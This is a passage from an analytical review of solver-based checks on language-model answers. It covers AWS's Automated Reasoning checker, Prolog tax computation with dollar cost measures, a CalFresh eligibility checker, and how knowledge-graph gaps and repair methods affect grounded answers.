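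An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstention, so they report recall beside it. They chose this measure because their customers run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval. That is sensible for an operator, but a passenger or clerk looking at an approved answer needs to know the chance that an approved answer is wrong, which is 1 in 18.

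Neither number belongs to the checker alone. Let π be the share of the chatbot's answers that are right, r the recall, and f the share of wrong answers that the checker approves (10/558, or 1.8%). Then

approval soundness = 1 − (1 − π)f

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

If r and f stay as they were on the benchmark and the chatbot is right 90% of the time, approval soundness rises to 99.8% and precision to 98.7%. If the chatbot is right only 30% of the time, they fall to 98.7% and 78.1%. Approvals are therefore less reliable when the chatbot is wrong more often, which is when a customer most needs the check. But r and f may not stay the same, because the authors made most of the wrong answers mechanically and note that real chatbots' errors may look different.

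### Does the solver do better than a panel of judges?

A simpler way to check an answer is to give a language model the document and ask whether the answer is right. An and colleagues tried this with three model judges that had to agree before an answer passed. They also tested SelfCheckGPT, which looks for inconsistencies between several responses to the same question.

| Method | Right approvals | Wrong approvals | Approval soundness | Precision | Recall |
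|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker, three translations | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| Checker, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| Three judges | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 976 | 118 | 93.0% | 89.2% | 86.3% |
| Approve nothing | 0 | 0 | 100% | undefined | 0% |

The judges made three times as many wrong approvals as the full checker, but also more than twice as many correct ones. About 1 in 13 of the judges' approvals was wrong, compared with 1 in 18 of the checker's. There were so few errors that this difference could easily be due to chance.

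The second row helps explain the 99.4%. With a single translation, the solver did about as well as the three judges. Requiring three translations to agree then removed 17 of the 27 wrong approvals (63%) and 148 of the 317 right ones (47%). The agreement test removed a larger share of the errors than of the correct approvals, but it gets above 99% largely by approving much less.

Some of the benefit may also come from the rules themselves. In a separate run of 1,566 decisions, the judges approved 304 right and 26 wrong answers when they read the original document, and 259 right and 18 wrong answers when they read the extracted rules instead.

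The table doesn't show that the checker returns each Valid result with the rules that the claim follows from, so an auditor can confirm the step with a different theorem prover. A judge gives only written reasons. For a company that has to justify decisions to a regulator, this advantage of the checker may matter more than a few points of recall. The checker takes an average of 5 to 15 seconds per answer, which could be acceptable for many chatbots.

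### "Up to 99% accuracy"

AWS advertises the product as having "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), but that figure is hard to find in the benchmark. AWS names no test or dataset behind it in the launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), and repeats the figure ten months later in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

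Accuracy usually means the share of all decisions that are correct. The checker made 169 right approvals and 548 justified refusals out of 1,689 decisions, which the paper reports as 42.4% accuracy. If "detecting correct responses" means recognising right answers as right, the matching figure is recall, which is 14.9%. Of the measures in the paper's main table, only approval soundness reaches 99%.

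The contrast is a little unfair to the product, because nobody had vetted the benchmark policies and AWS expects its customers to vet theirs. Accuracy is also a poor measure for a safeguard. Approving every answer would have scored 67%, well above the checker, while letting through all 558 wrong answers. A later AWS post, *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, limits the claim to "unambiguous translations", which excludes cases where the three models disagree. The figure may well be true of the remaining cases, but the paper's main table doesn't report them separately, and the checker approved fewer than half of the right answers in the benchmark.

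### What vetting changed at an airline

An and colleagues formalized Ryanair's refund policy twice to see how much human correction helps. One version was not vetted, and a person spent several hours vetting and correcting the other. They tested both versions on 62 items: sentences from the policy, questions and answers from a language model, and questions and answers from three people.

| | Right approvals (of 44) | Wrong approvals (of 18) | Approval soundness | Precision | Recall |
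|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without vetting | 11 | 2 | 96.8% | 84.6% | 25.0% |
| With vetting | 20 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 45.5% |

One of the errors they found concerns passengers whom the airline refuses to let on board. The policy begins with a broad statement that you get no refund if your flight operated and you did not travel. Exceptions follow later in the document, and denied boarding is one of them. The language model formalized the two passages separately and produced these rules:

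```
(=> (and didFlightOperate (not didPassengerTravel))
    (not isRefundEligible))

(=> (= flightDisruptionReason DENIED_BOARDING)
    isRefundEligible)
```

Suppose a chatbot correctly tells a passenger who was denied boarding that she can have a refund. The first rule makes her ineligible because her flight operated and she did not travel, but the second rule makes her eligible. Together, the rules imply that no such passenger can exist, so the checker returns Impossible. It also names the two rules, so a person can see that the first needs an exception. If the language model had missed the later passage, there would have been no conflict, and the checker would have certified the wrong answer, "no refund", as Valid.

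Formalizing the policy also exposed questions that its text does not answer and only the airline can settle. The policy offers a refund for delays of at least five hours but does not make clear whether a passenger who took the delayed flight can still claim it. It also does not specify what happens if a death occurs on the day of travel.

The improvement in recall is plausible and large. The perfect precision is less certain because it rests on only 20 approvals, which is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true error rate of up to about 14%. Also, only about a third of the items were held back during vetting, so the person correcting the policy may have fixed exactly the faults that the other items exposed. Even after vetting, the checker did not approve 24 of the 44 right answers.

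### Letting the chatbot try again

When the checker withholds approval, the chatbot can use its feedback to revise the answer. An and colleagues tried this with vetted policies from six businesses, and the share of answers that were Valid rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds of revision.

How well revision worked depended on the first verdict. Within five rounds, 83% of Invalid answers and 69% of Satisfiable ones became Valid. In the park example, the chatbot could use the solver's two cases to write that $35.40 is enough if the visitor buys 15 credits. Only 25% of answers with an ambiguous translation became Valid, and no Impossible ones did. In those cases the fault may well lie in the policy, which the chatbot cannot change.

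The rise to 46% shows that the chatbot learned to satisfy the checker. It is harder to tell whether the answers also became correct, because the same checker decided which ones counted as Valid. A companion experiment on the ConditionalQA items used outside judges. The number of Valid answers rose from 55 to 123 after up to ten rounds. The percentages in the paper imply that a panel of three judges rejected about 53 of those 123, and that another judge, which used prompts from a benchmark called FACTS Grounding, rejected about 32. These judges can also be wrong. On the main benchmark, the panel did not approve two thirds of the correct answers, so many of its rejections here are probably mistaken too. Human labels exist for the 14 questions that the documents do not answer. The checker passed a revised answer to only one of these, while the panel passed nine when it was used as the checker.

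Repeated attempts also give a wrong answer more chances to be approved. If each attempt had an independent 1.8% chance of passing, a wrong answer with three revisions would pass about 7% of the time. This is only a rough estimate, because rewrites of one answer are hardly independent and feedback should correct some wrong answers.

### Is a deferral harmless?

An and colleagues defend the checker's low recall, writing that it means "more deferrals, not more failures". When the checker withholds approval, the chatbot can revise its answer or a support agent can take over. The checker is meant for regulated industries, where a wrong approval does real damage.

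The argument is right about the wrong approvals themselves. A missed refund that an employee corrects an hour later does less harm than a false promise repeated to thousands of customers. But at the benchmark's rates, the checker would approve only 106 of 1,000 answers, 6 of them wrongly, and defer the other 894, including 570 that were right. If a company sent all the deferred answers to its staff, the checker would spare them about a tenth of the work, and the company would have to vet a policy and pay for three translations per answer. The saving could be several times larger with a well-vetted policy, since the checker approved about a third of the airline's 62 items.

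The authors add that, at 99.4% soundness, a Valid verdict gives enough assurance to reduce review. Soundness is somewhat misleading here, because whether staff can skip an approved answer depends on how many approved answers are wrong, which was 5.6% on the benchmark. That error rate may be acceptable for a question about park tickets, but it probably isn't for a mortgage.

The defence also assumes that any result other than Valid leads to a deferral, but the checker only reports results, and each customer decides how to act on them. For Satisfiable answers, one option AWS recommends is to serve the response with a caveat that it may be incomplete. An answer with a missing condition would then reach the user, and the 99.4% would no longer describe the system, because it counts every such case as a refusal. A customer who finds the checker too strict can also lower the agreement threshold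 from three translations to two. On the benchmark, that setting produced 22 more correct approvals and 4 more wrong ones, so roughly one in six or seven of the additional approvals was wrong.

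## Does answering by query reduce costly errors?

Amazon's benchmark counts every wrong approval equally, whether the chatbot is off by one dollar or a thousand. But some errors cost far more than others, and handing a case to a person also costs money. Jurayj and colleagues assign dollar costs to both errors and handoffs for their Prolog-based tax system.

### One hundred tax cases, three methods

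The team used 100 invented cases from SARA, a public test of reasoning about US federal tax law. Each case describes a taxpayer and asks how much tax they owe. An answer is right only if it matches the true figure to the dollar.

In the direct method, the model works out the tax in words and always gives an answer. In the program method, the model translates both the statutes and the facts for the solver, and the system abstains if the program fails or times out. The third method abstains under the same conditions, but the model translates only the facts, and the solver uses expert-written statutes. The model also receives expert translations of the five most similar cases among the other 99.

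### What a wrong return costs

If y is the true tax and ŷ is the system's answer, the cost of one case is as follows.

| Outcome | Cost |
|---|---|
| The answer is too high | ŷ − y |
| The answer is too low by more than $5,000 and by more than 10% of y | 0.2 × (y − ŷ) |
| The system abstains | $270 |
| Anything else | $0 |

The second line follows a penalty in US tax law for substantial understatements. The $270 is what the average American spends on filing a return, according to the IRS. The average cost over all 100 cases is the break-even price, the least a company could charge per return if it covered its customers' losses.

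If the true tax on a return is $20,000, the penalty applies only to understatements of more than $5,000, because $5,000 is larger than 10% of the tax ($2,000). An answer of $12,000 is $8,000 too low and costs 0.2 × $8,000 = $1,600. An answer of $16,000 is $4,000 too low and costs nothing. An answer of $21,000 is $1,000 too high and costs the full $1,000.

The middle case shows one weakness of the formula, since a system that took $4,000 off every large tax bill would incur no cost. The formula also omits interest on late tax, the time and stress of an audit, and the separate penalty for negligence, which might apply to someone who lets a chatbot do their taxes. It assumes the IRS catches every substantial understatement and nobody ever recovers an overpayment, although taxpayers can amend their returns. The prices are therefore better for comparing methods than for predicting what a real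 service would cost.

They are also very sensitive to a few very large tax bills. A system that always answers "$0" has a break-even price of $16,227, which implies that the average true tax in the set is above $80,000.

### Results without expert rules

The table gives results for four models when nobody had translated the statutes for them. GPT-5 and o3 are OpenAI models, and Llama 3.3 70B is a smaller one from Meta. "Direct, twice" means the model answered directly twice and the system abstained unless the answers matched. The last column is $270 times the share of cases where the system abstained; the rest of each price comes from wrong answers.

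| Model and method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Break-even price | Part due to abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, direct | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 | $0 |
| GPT-5, program | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 | $92 |
| GPT-5, direct, twice | 73 | 9 | 18 | $219 | $49 |
| o3, direct | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,432 | $0 |
| o3, program | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47 | $27 |
| o3, direct, twice | 41 | 17 | 42 | $3,472 | $113 |
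| DeepSeek-R1, direct | 74 | 26 | 0 | $304 | $0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, program | 38 | 10 | 52 | $250 | $140 |
| DeepSeek-R1, direct, twice | 66 | 12 | 22 | $94 | $59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, direct | 9 | 91 | 0 | $1,066 | $0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, program | 1 | 43 | 56 | $252,028 | $151 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 100 | $270 | $270 |

The bottom row is the baseline. GPT-5 got 76 of the 100 cases right by answering directly, but a company would have done slightly better by sending every customer to a human preparer.

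The program method can go badly wrong with Llama, whose 43 wrong answers cost about $25 million in total. The uncertainty in the cost estimate is larger than the estimate itself, so a few absurdly large overstatements probably account for most of it. The model had got the rules wrong, but the solver computed their consequences correctly and the programs returned a number without an error, so nothing caused the system to abstain.

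### Fewer answers or better answers?

A system's price can fall because it answers better or because it answers less often. With o3, the answers did improve, as the program method raised the number of right answers from 56 to 75 and abstained on only 10 cases. It answered far more often than Amazon's checker, which approved about one in seven right answers.

GPT-5's right answers, by contrast, fell from 76 to 53 when it wrote programs. If it had answered directly but skipped 34 cases at random, it would have got about 50 right and 16 wrong on average, close to the 53 right and 13 wrong it got by writing programs. But its break-even price would have been about $289 instead of $123. Writing programs seems to have avoided a few very expensive mistakes, though this is uncertain because the 90% confidence interval for the direct method runs from about $11 to $588.

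A system can also abstain without a solver, by comparing two direct answers. DeepSeek-R1 did much better this way than by writing a program, with more right answers and a price of $94 instead of $250. GPT-5 also gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones, although its few remaining errors were expensive. Only o3 clearly needed the solver, because the comparison did not catch its large mistakes.

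A 70-billion-parameter version of R1 built on Llama is an extreme example. Writing programs cut its cost from $1,257 to $266, but it did so by abstaining on 97 of the 100 cases.

### Results with expert rules

Once people had translated the statutes, most models improved a great deal.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
| GPT-4.1 | 87 | 8 | 5 | $247.99 |
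| GPT-4.1, two matching runs | 81 | 5 | 14 | $40.08 |
| o3 | 81 | 13 | 6 | $60.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78 | 18 | 4 | $468.66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40 | 16 | 44 | $378.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 | 27 | 3 | $1,917.32 |

GPT-5's gain is mostly a gain in the quality of its answers. It got 10 more cases right than by answering directly and 15 fewer wrong, and it abstained on only 5. Those five abstentions account for $13.50 of the $15.78, so its nine wrong answers added only $2.28 to the average. (The paper's discussion credits the $15.78 to a version that required two matching runs. That version abstained on ten cases, which alone would cost $27, and the results table gives its price as $29.28.)

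GPT-4.1 had one more right answer and one fewer wrong answer than GPT-5, but its price was almost 16 times as high. Llama went from 9 right answers to 70 and still cost more than when it answered directly. Error counts are therefore a poor guide to what these systems cost, but the prices are also an imperfect guide, because one or two returns can change them so much.

Reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, were often worse than ordinary chat models at translating facts for the expert rules. DeepSeek-R1 got 40 cases right, while its chat counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, got 78. Jurayj and colleagues suggest that training a model to reason at length may interfere with the simpler job of copying a translation pattern.

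The conditions behind the $15.78 were very favourable. SARA covers nine sections of the tax code, which its creators edited to be self-contained and unambiguous. People then translated every section and every case into Prolog, and the expert program's output is treated as the correct answer. If a model translates the facts as the experts did, it cannot get the wrong tax. No rule can be missing and no term can be open to dispute, whereas a store with gaps might return a wrong figure with the same apparent certainty. Jurayj and colleagues accept that requiring hand-translated statutes is demanding, but they point out that projects have already encoded the French tax code and that tax software companies build similar programs.

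Real returns also involve more than nine sections. In mid-2025 the best model in *TaxCalcBench* (2025) computed fewer than a third of realistic US returns correctly. In 2026 DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, tested nine models on preparing full returns for a simulated taxpayer who revealed some facts only when asked. It found that the task was still difficult. A solver does not help if the model never asks for a fact it needs, such as whether the taxpayer has a second job.

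### Newer models on the same cases

Direct answers on the tax amounts have improved only a little since the original study, in which GPT-5 got 76% right. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) reran the comparison with expert rules on twelve models, and the best direct score was 82%, from GPT-5.1. GPT-4o got 10% of tax amounts exactly right when it calculated them itself and 82% when it translated for the solver. The gain was smaller for stronger models: GPT-5.2 rose from 73% to 87.5%, Gemini 3 Pro from 81% to 87.5%, and GPT-5 from 80% to 83%.

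SARA also has 276 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given section applies to a taxpayer. All twelve models did better on these without the solver. Gemini 3 Pro scored 95% when answering directly and 87% when using Prolog. When a question needs little calculation, translating to Prolog adds a chance of error and the solver helps little.

The rerun reports only accuracy, so it doesn't show how often the newer systems abstained or how expensive their mistakes were. It confirms that a complete expert store still helps with calculations, but how much it helps depends heavily on how the direct method is set up. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) gave six models 91 of the same cases and required a single number as the answer to each. GPT-5.2, which did no reasoning beforehand in this setup, came within 1% of the true tax in 7% of cases. Qwen3.7-Plus and GPT-5 mini,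 which reasoned first, did so in 90% and 88%.

Sadowski and Chudziak mainly wanted to know whether models abstain when they should. In one case, Alice was paid $39,212 in 2017, her spouse Bob had no income, and they filed separately, so Alice owed $6,621. The researchers added a sentence saying the couple filed jointly. GPT-5 mini still answered $6,621 despite the contradiction. Across 108 altered cases, the four most accurate models abstained 0% to 15% of the time and usually gave the answer to the original case.

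The same models identified most of these contradictions when a separate prompt asked only whether the facts were complete and consistent. Adding that one call, and abstaining whenever it reported a contradiction, raised abstention for these four models to between 77% and 83%. It lowered accuracy on the unaltered cases by at most about 5 percentage points. This further suggests that some of the benefit of abstention is available without a solver. A solver might not have caught the contradiction anyway, because the vocabulary listed in Kordjamshidi and colleagues' prompt has a term for a joint return but none for a separate one, so the conflict could be lost when the facts are translated into that vocabulary.

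### Beyond tax, without expert rules

*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tested the harder version of the method, in which the model must write the rules itself, on difficult cases from four areas of law and policy. It compared eight models' direct answers with programs they wrote, either from instructions alone or after seeing worked examples. The table shows how many models scored higher by writing a program than by answering directly.

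| Type of question (number of cases) | Program, no examples | Program, with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tax owed (35) | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Tax, yes or no (30) | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Airline baggage fees (80) | 1 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| State housing law, yes or no (78) | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Immigration appeals (28) | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

On tax amounts, writing a program without examples raised GPT-5.1's score from 16% to 44% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 41% to 22%. On baggage fees, o3 scored 38% when answering directly, 19% with a program, and 91% with a program after seeing examples. Comparing the 91% with the 38% favours programs, because the direct method had no examples to learn from. Dou and colleagues also discarded cases for which two attempts at a reference program had failed, which probably favours programs too. However, they counted every abstention as an error, so the scores leave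 out the main advantage the method had in the original tax study. They did find that programs led to more abstentions and fewer mistakes than direct answers.

The mistakes differed by subject. The team examined cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 had failed on every attempt when answering by program. In housing law, more than nine in ten of these failures came from applying the wrong rule. In the tax calculations, the most common error was a wrongly recorded fact, such as filing status, and with baggage fees it was a mistake in arithmetic or a threshold. Expert-written rules would remove most cases of applying the wrong rule but would not fix wrongly recorded facts, which is consistent with the large improvement they brought in the original study.

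### Decisions about public benefits

A wrong decision about food assistance can leave a household without money for groceries. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) built a checker for CalFresh, California's version of the federal food programme SNAP. A language model translated the state's eligibility rules into logic, and an SMT solver then tested whether an agency's stated reason for a decision was consistent with those rules.

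In one case, the agency ended benefits for a person living alone in San Diego County because their income was too high. The record shows $728.11 in earnings and $1,950.30 in unemployment insurance, a total of $2,678.41 against a limit of $2,082. The solver found the explanation consistent with the rules. When the researchers changed the decision to "eligible" and kept the same explanation, the solver reported a contradiction and identified the income rule.

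They did this with 50 cases from appeal hearings, and the solver gave the expected verdict on about 98% of the 100 versions. It was less reliable at naming the rule involved, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) ranging from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship. But reversing a decision creates an obvious contradiction, and a real agency is more likely to miscount income or overlook an exemption. The researchers scored the verdicts against their own reversals, not the hearing judges' rulings, and did not test whether a language model could spot the same contradictions unaided. The experiment therefore shows that a solver can check an official explanation, but not whether this would prevent wrongful denials.

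Models on their own still have plenty of room to improve here. In October 2026, the best score was about 77% on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, which tests how well models help people apply for, keep and use SNAP benefits.

### Does grounding help most where training data are thin?

If a model already knows a field well, a store of facts about it should add little. Luong Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems*, report evidence for this. They gave models 50 business tasks from five industries, with or without a structured description of the industry's terms, typical figures, rules and job roles. On a scale from 0 to 1, the description raised Claude Sonnet 4's average score by 0.29 in Vietnamese banking and 0.28 in Vietnamese insurance, but by an average of 0.12 in three industries set in English-speaking markets. On some well-known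 topics it lowered the score, for example from 1.00 to 0.42 on a question about a payment-card security standard.

This result supports the general idea better than it supports symbolic queries. The system only placed the description in the prompt; it had no solver and ran no query. Ordinary paragraphs with similar content did at least as well overall, scoring 0.83 against 0.77 for the structured version. The correct answers came from the same descriptions, so the prompt sometimes contained the expected answer. The Vietnamese tasks also started from lower scores and had more room to rise. A language model graded the answers, and Luong Tuan had developed the platform that ran the descriptions.

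Kordjamshidi and colleagues ran a better test, with a real solver and rules that no model can have seen in training. They first checked whether models had memorised SARA by asking them to pick out its exact wording from near-copies. After correction for guessing, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90% and GPT-4.1 about 31% to 37%. They then changed the figures in the statutes and the cases, and updated the expert Prolog rules to match.

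Averaged over the twelve models, direct accuracy on tax amounts fell from 58% to 50%, while accuracy with the solver fell only from 83% to 80%. For GPT-5, the solver's advantage grew from 3 points to 15. But Gemini 3 Pro's advantage barely changed, and o4-mini lost 15 points even with the solver. Still, the average result suggests that the small gains on the original cases understate how much an expert store helps when the rules are new, provided someone has already translated them correctly.

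## What happens when the store lacks what the decision needs?

In the tax experiments with expert rules, people had already put everything the questions needed into the store. Few real stores are that complete. The harm from a gap depends on what is missing and how the system responds.

### Four kinds of gap

A store can lack a fact, a rule, an exception to a rule, or a concept, and it can also hold an entry that is no longer true. In the pharmacy, these problems lead to different results.

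| Gap | Example | What the solver returns |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | Nobody entered the interaction between drugs A and B | No conflict |
| Missing rule | Interactions run both ways, but no rule covers this | No conflict |
| Missing exception | The interaction is harmless at Maria's low dose | A conflict, with a valid derivation |
| Missing concept | Nothing in the store represents kidney function | An answer that leaves her kidneys out |
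| Outdated entry | Maria stopped taking drug A last month | A conflict, with a valid derivation |

When a needed fact or rule is missing, the search fails, and a careful designer can treat that failure as "unknown". When an exception is missing or an entry is outdated, the solver still finds a valid derivation, so no failed search warns of the problem. Flagging a needless conflict mostly wastes a pharmacist's time, but the same kind of gap can do real damage elsewhere, as it would have at the airline if the refund rules had lacked the denied-boarding exception.

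A system that doesn't abstain can respond to a gap in three ways. It can treat missing information as a "no". It can approve an answer because the store supports part of it. Or it can let the model fill the gap from parametric memory.

### Reading absence as "no"

Li and Song (2026) prove in *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* that a better search program cannot solve the problem of a store that lacks what the decision needs. In their example, someone asks when the baseball team whose mascot is Lou Seal last won the World Series, and the model proposes 2014. The store records that Lou Seal belongs to the San Francisco Giants, but it has no entry for their last title.

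Suppose two possible worlds, W₁ and W₂, would both have produced the store R, and the proposed answer a is true in W₁ but false in W₂. Any fixed rule h that accepts or rejects the answer based on the question q, the store and the answer has the same inputs in both worlds, so h(q, R, a) is the same in both. The rule therefore either accepts a false answer in W₂ or rejects a true one in W₁.

The more facts an answer needs, the more likely the store is to lack one of them. If the store holds k necessary facts with independent probabilities c₁, …, cₖ, it holds all of them with probability c₁ × … × cₖ. With three facts at 90% each, the chance of having all three is about 73%. This estimate is rough because real gaps tend to cluster.

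Li and Song therefore separate claims that the store merely fails to support from claims that it contradicts and claims that its language cannot express. They also propose making unsupported answers less likely instead of discarding them. If p(a) is the model's own probability for an answer and E(a) is a penalty for poor support, the new probability is

p′(a) ∝ p(a) · e^(−λE(a)),

where λ controls how much the store counts. Suppose the model gives 80% to an unsupported answer with a penalty of 1, and 20% to a supported rival with no penalty. With λ = 2, the unsupported answer falls to 35% and its rival rises to 65%. An infinite penalty would remove the unsupported answer altogether, which is what the closed-world assumption does.

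The softer method keeps a possibly true answer available for further checking, but it doesn't settle whether a gate should approve a prescription. For that decision, Li and Song recommend searching again, verifying the claim elsewhere or abstaining. They accept a strict rule if someone can certify that the store is complete for the relevant relation, or if the rule enforces safety and makes no claim about truth. A rule that denies any call without a permit is of the second kind.

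### Approving a fake doctor's note

The AWS documentation gives an example of the second response. A student says they can hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. The AWS checker might find this claim Valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake.

Suppose the school's policy contains this rule:

```
(=> hasDoctorsNote lateSubmissionAllowed)
```

The models that translate the claim can set `hasDoctorsNote` to true, but their vocabulary has no way to express that the note is fake. If all three leave that detail out, their translations agree, and the solver correctly derives from them that the student may submit late. Requiring agreement doesn't catch the omission, because all three models are limited to the same vocabulary.

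The service now generates a report with each new policy that scores how much of the source document the rules cover and links each rule to the statements behind it. The report could expose a passage about forged notes that the model failed to formalize. But it compares the rules only with the document, so a policy could get a perfect score even if the school never thought to mention forgery.

### Deleting facts on purpose

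Researchers measure the effect of gaps by deleting facts from a store and asking the same questions again. They mostly use knowledge graphs, which store each fact as a link between two entries, such as Lou Seal and the San Francisco Giants. Many later studies follow the procedure of *Generate-on-Graph* (2024), which deletes a given share of the facts on the path from a question to its answer. With 40% of those facts gone, GPT-3.5 did worse using one graph method than using no graph.

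El Khatib and Difallah (2026) ran the test on newer models in *Explore-over-Graph*. They took questions from WebQSP, where most answers are one link away, and CWQ, where answers usually take several links. The table shows the percentage answered correctly. In Think-on-Graph, the model follows existing links from entry to entry. Explore-over-Graph, the researchers' own method, also guesses missing links. ChatKBQA, an older system, writes a formal query and runs it on the graph.

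| System | WebQSP, complete | WebQSP, 40% deleted | CWQ, complete | CWQ, 40% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatKBQA | 78.1 | 49.5 | 76.5 | 39.3 |
| GPT-5.5, no graph | 79.1 | 79.1 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.5, Think-on-Graph | 86.2 | 78.6 | 78.0 | 74.1 |
| GPT-5.5, Explore-over-Graph | 87.3 | 83.8 | 80.5 | 75.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no graph | 80.7 | 80.7 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Think-on-Graph | 85.8 | 78.6 | 72.6 | 68.2 |
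| Claude Opus 4.8, Explore-over-Graph | 89.2 | 85.4 | 77.6 | 68.8 |

With facts missing from the graph, ChatKBQA lost 29 points on WebQSP and 37 on CWQ, whereas GPT-5.5 lost only 8 and 4 when it walked the graph. Much of that difference probably comes from what GPT-5.5 learned in training, since it answers three quarters or more of the questions without a graph. A user who only wants correct answers will prefer GPT-5.5, but its small loss is a concern when the store is supposed to support each answer, because the model is evidently giving many answers that the remaining facts don't support.

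Deletion can also make a question unanswerable from the store, and a wrong answer then reveals little about how well the system reasons. *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this in its BRINK test by deleting only facts that the remaining facts imply. For example, the test can delete the fact that Jaxon is Justin Bieber's brother if the graph still records Jeremy Bieber as the parent of both. Given the remaining facts and the rule that connects them, GPT-4o answered 90% to 94% of the questions correctly.

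Systems that had to find the connection themselves did much worse. On BRINK's questions from Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph, El Khatib and Difallah report that StructGPT, the best untrained method on the complete graph, fell from an F1 score of 0.81 to 0.40 when the graph was incomplete. Across BRINK, the search never found the connecting facts in about 70% of failures. In the rest, the model had the facts but still answered incorrectly. For example, one system retrieved the link between Ian Holm and Penelope Wilton but answered "Marriage" when asked for Holm's spouse.

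A solver would derive these answers if the store contained the rules. But a program found the rules by looking for patterns in the graph, and it kept any rule whose conclusion was recorded in at least 30% of the cases where its conditions held. Some of the other cases may be gaps in the graph, and others may be real exceptions. A company that added such rules to its store would be replacing missing facts with guesses.

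Real stores also go out of date, which random deletion does not reproduce. Liu, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Debate over Mixed-knowledge*, therefore built a test from actual updates to public knowledge. On 200 of its questions, two gap-filling methods scored only 13.5% and 14.5%. The questions also require several steps, so outdated entries are not the only reason for the low scores. Diagnostic tests such as *MissDiag* (2026) show how systems handle missing knowledge in more detail than a single accuracy score.

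### Which repairs help?

Explore-over-Graph fills gaps by using patterns in the rest of the graph. If the graph lacks Prince William's wife, the method suggests a "spouse" link because people often have one, scores every entry by how well it would fit at the other end, and gives the model the highest scorers to choose from. With GPT-3.5 and 40% of the key facts deleted, it answered 77.6% of WebQSP questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 62.0% without the scoring of likely entries, but only to 73.8% without the suggestions of likely links.

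On BRINK's Wikidata questions, Explore-over-Graph's F1 score fell from 0.71 to 0.52, so it recovered only some of what StructGPT lost. Two methods trained on similar questions fell less, one from 0.78 to 0.62 and the other from 0.79 to 0.68. But Zhou and colleagues found that one trained method did worse than an untrained one on simple two-way relations such as "sibling".

Generate-on-Graph fills gaps in the graph from the model's memory. This works for famous people and places but fails when the model can't recognise the entries. Zhou and colleagues tested it on invented families whose members had numbers for names. A question such as "Who is 139's brother?" can have several right answers, only one of which depends on the deleted fact. The share of questions for which the method found at least one right answer barely changed, at 58% compared with 60% on the complete graph. But among those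 successes, the share that included the answer depending on the deleted fact fell from 96% to 28%.

Sometimes the store has the information under a different name. Gao and Metaxas (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Edges*, describe graphs with separate, unconnected entries for "butterfly", "adult butterflies" and "female butterflies". Merging them would imply that males lay eggs. Their method connects similar entries only while answering a question, and the model discards connections that don't fit. That made answers more accurate, but each connection again rests on the model's judgement about what probably belongs together.

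In all of these repairs, the system uses facts that nobody entered. An approval based on those facts needs to show which links are guesses, because otherwise an auditor would assume they came from the checked store.

### True facts that no passage supports

One safeguard is to accept a restored fact only if a document supports it. Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026) tested the idea behind this in *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*. They knew which facts had been in the complete graph, so they could check separately whether a restored fact was correct and whether any text supported it.

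The researchers made four incomplete graphs by deleting 20% or 40% of the key facts for WebQSP and CWQ, and used 300 questions from each. Generate-on-Graph filled the gaps from the memory of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and accepted everything the model generated. The researchers' own method, TGComplete, took candidate facts from Wikipedia passages and accepted one only if the text seemed to support it and it did not conflict with the graph.

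For each correct restored fact, a program then searched all 6,040 articles in the collection for any that named both things the fact linked. A second language model judged whether each of these articles supported the fact. The table shows the share of correct restored facts that no article supported.

| Test and share deleted | Generate-on-Graph | TGComplete |
|---|---|---|
| CWQ, 20% | 89.8% | 75.9% |
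| CWQ, 40% | 96.4% | 86.1% |
| WebQSP, 20% | 93.9% | 86.4% |
| WebQSP, 40% | 94.4% | 92.4% |

Between 76% and 96% of the correct facts had no supporting passage. Many of the facts in these graphs are database entries that nobody would write out as a sentence. Others concern obscure people and places, or can be inferred only by combining several sentences. Two names can also appear in the same article for an unrelated reason. For example, when the program looked for evidence that people speak English in Cyprus, it found an article that mentioned English and "James II of Cyprus".

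A true fact can be verified from a collection only if someone has written it down and the collection includes that document. In the results for Generate-on-Graph on CWQ with 40% deleted, an initial search for short passages found support for about 4% of the correct facts and about 4% of the incorrect ones, so having a supporting passage did not distinguish true facts from false ones.

The search required a single article to support the whole fact, and it left out tables, Wikipedia's summary boxes and the wider web, so the study does not show that these facts are unverifiable in general. A search that combined several sources might find support for many more. Still, a system that accepts only facts with a supporting passage will reject many true ones.

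### What abstaining cost

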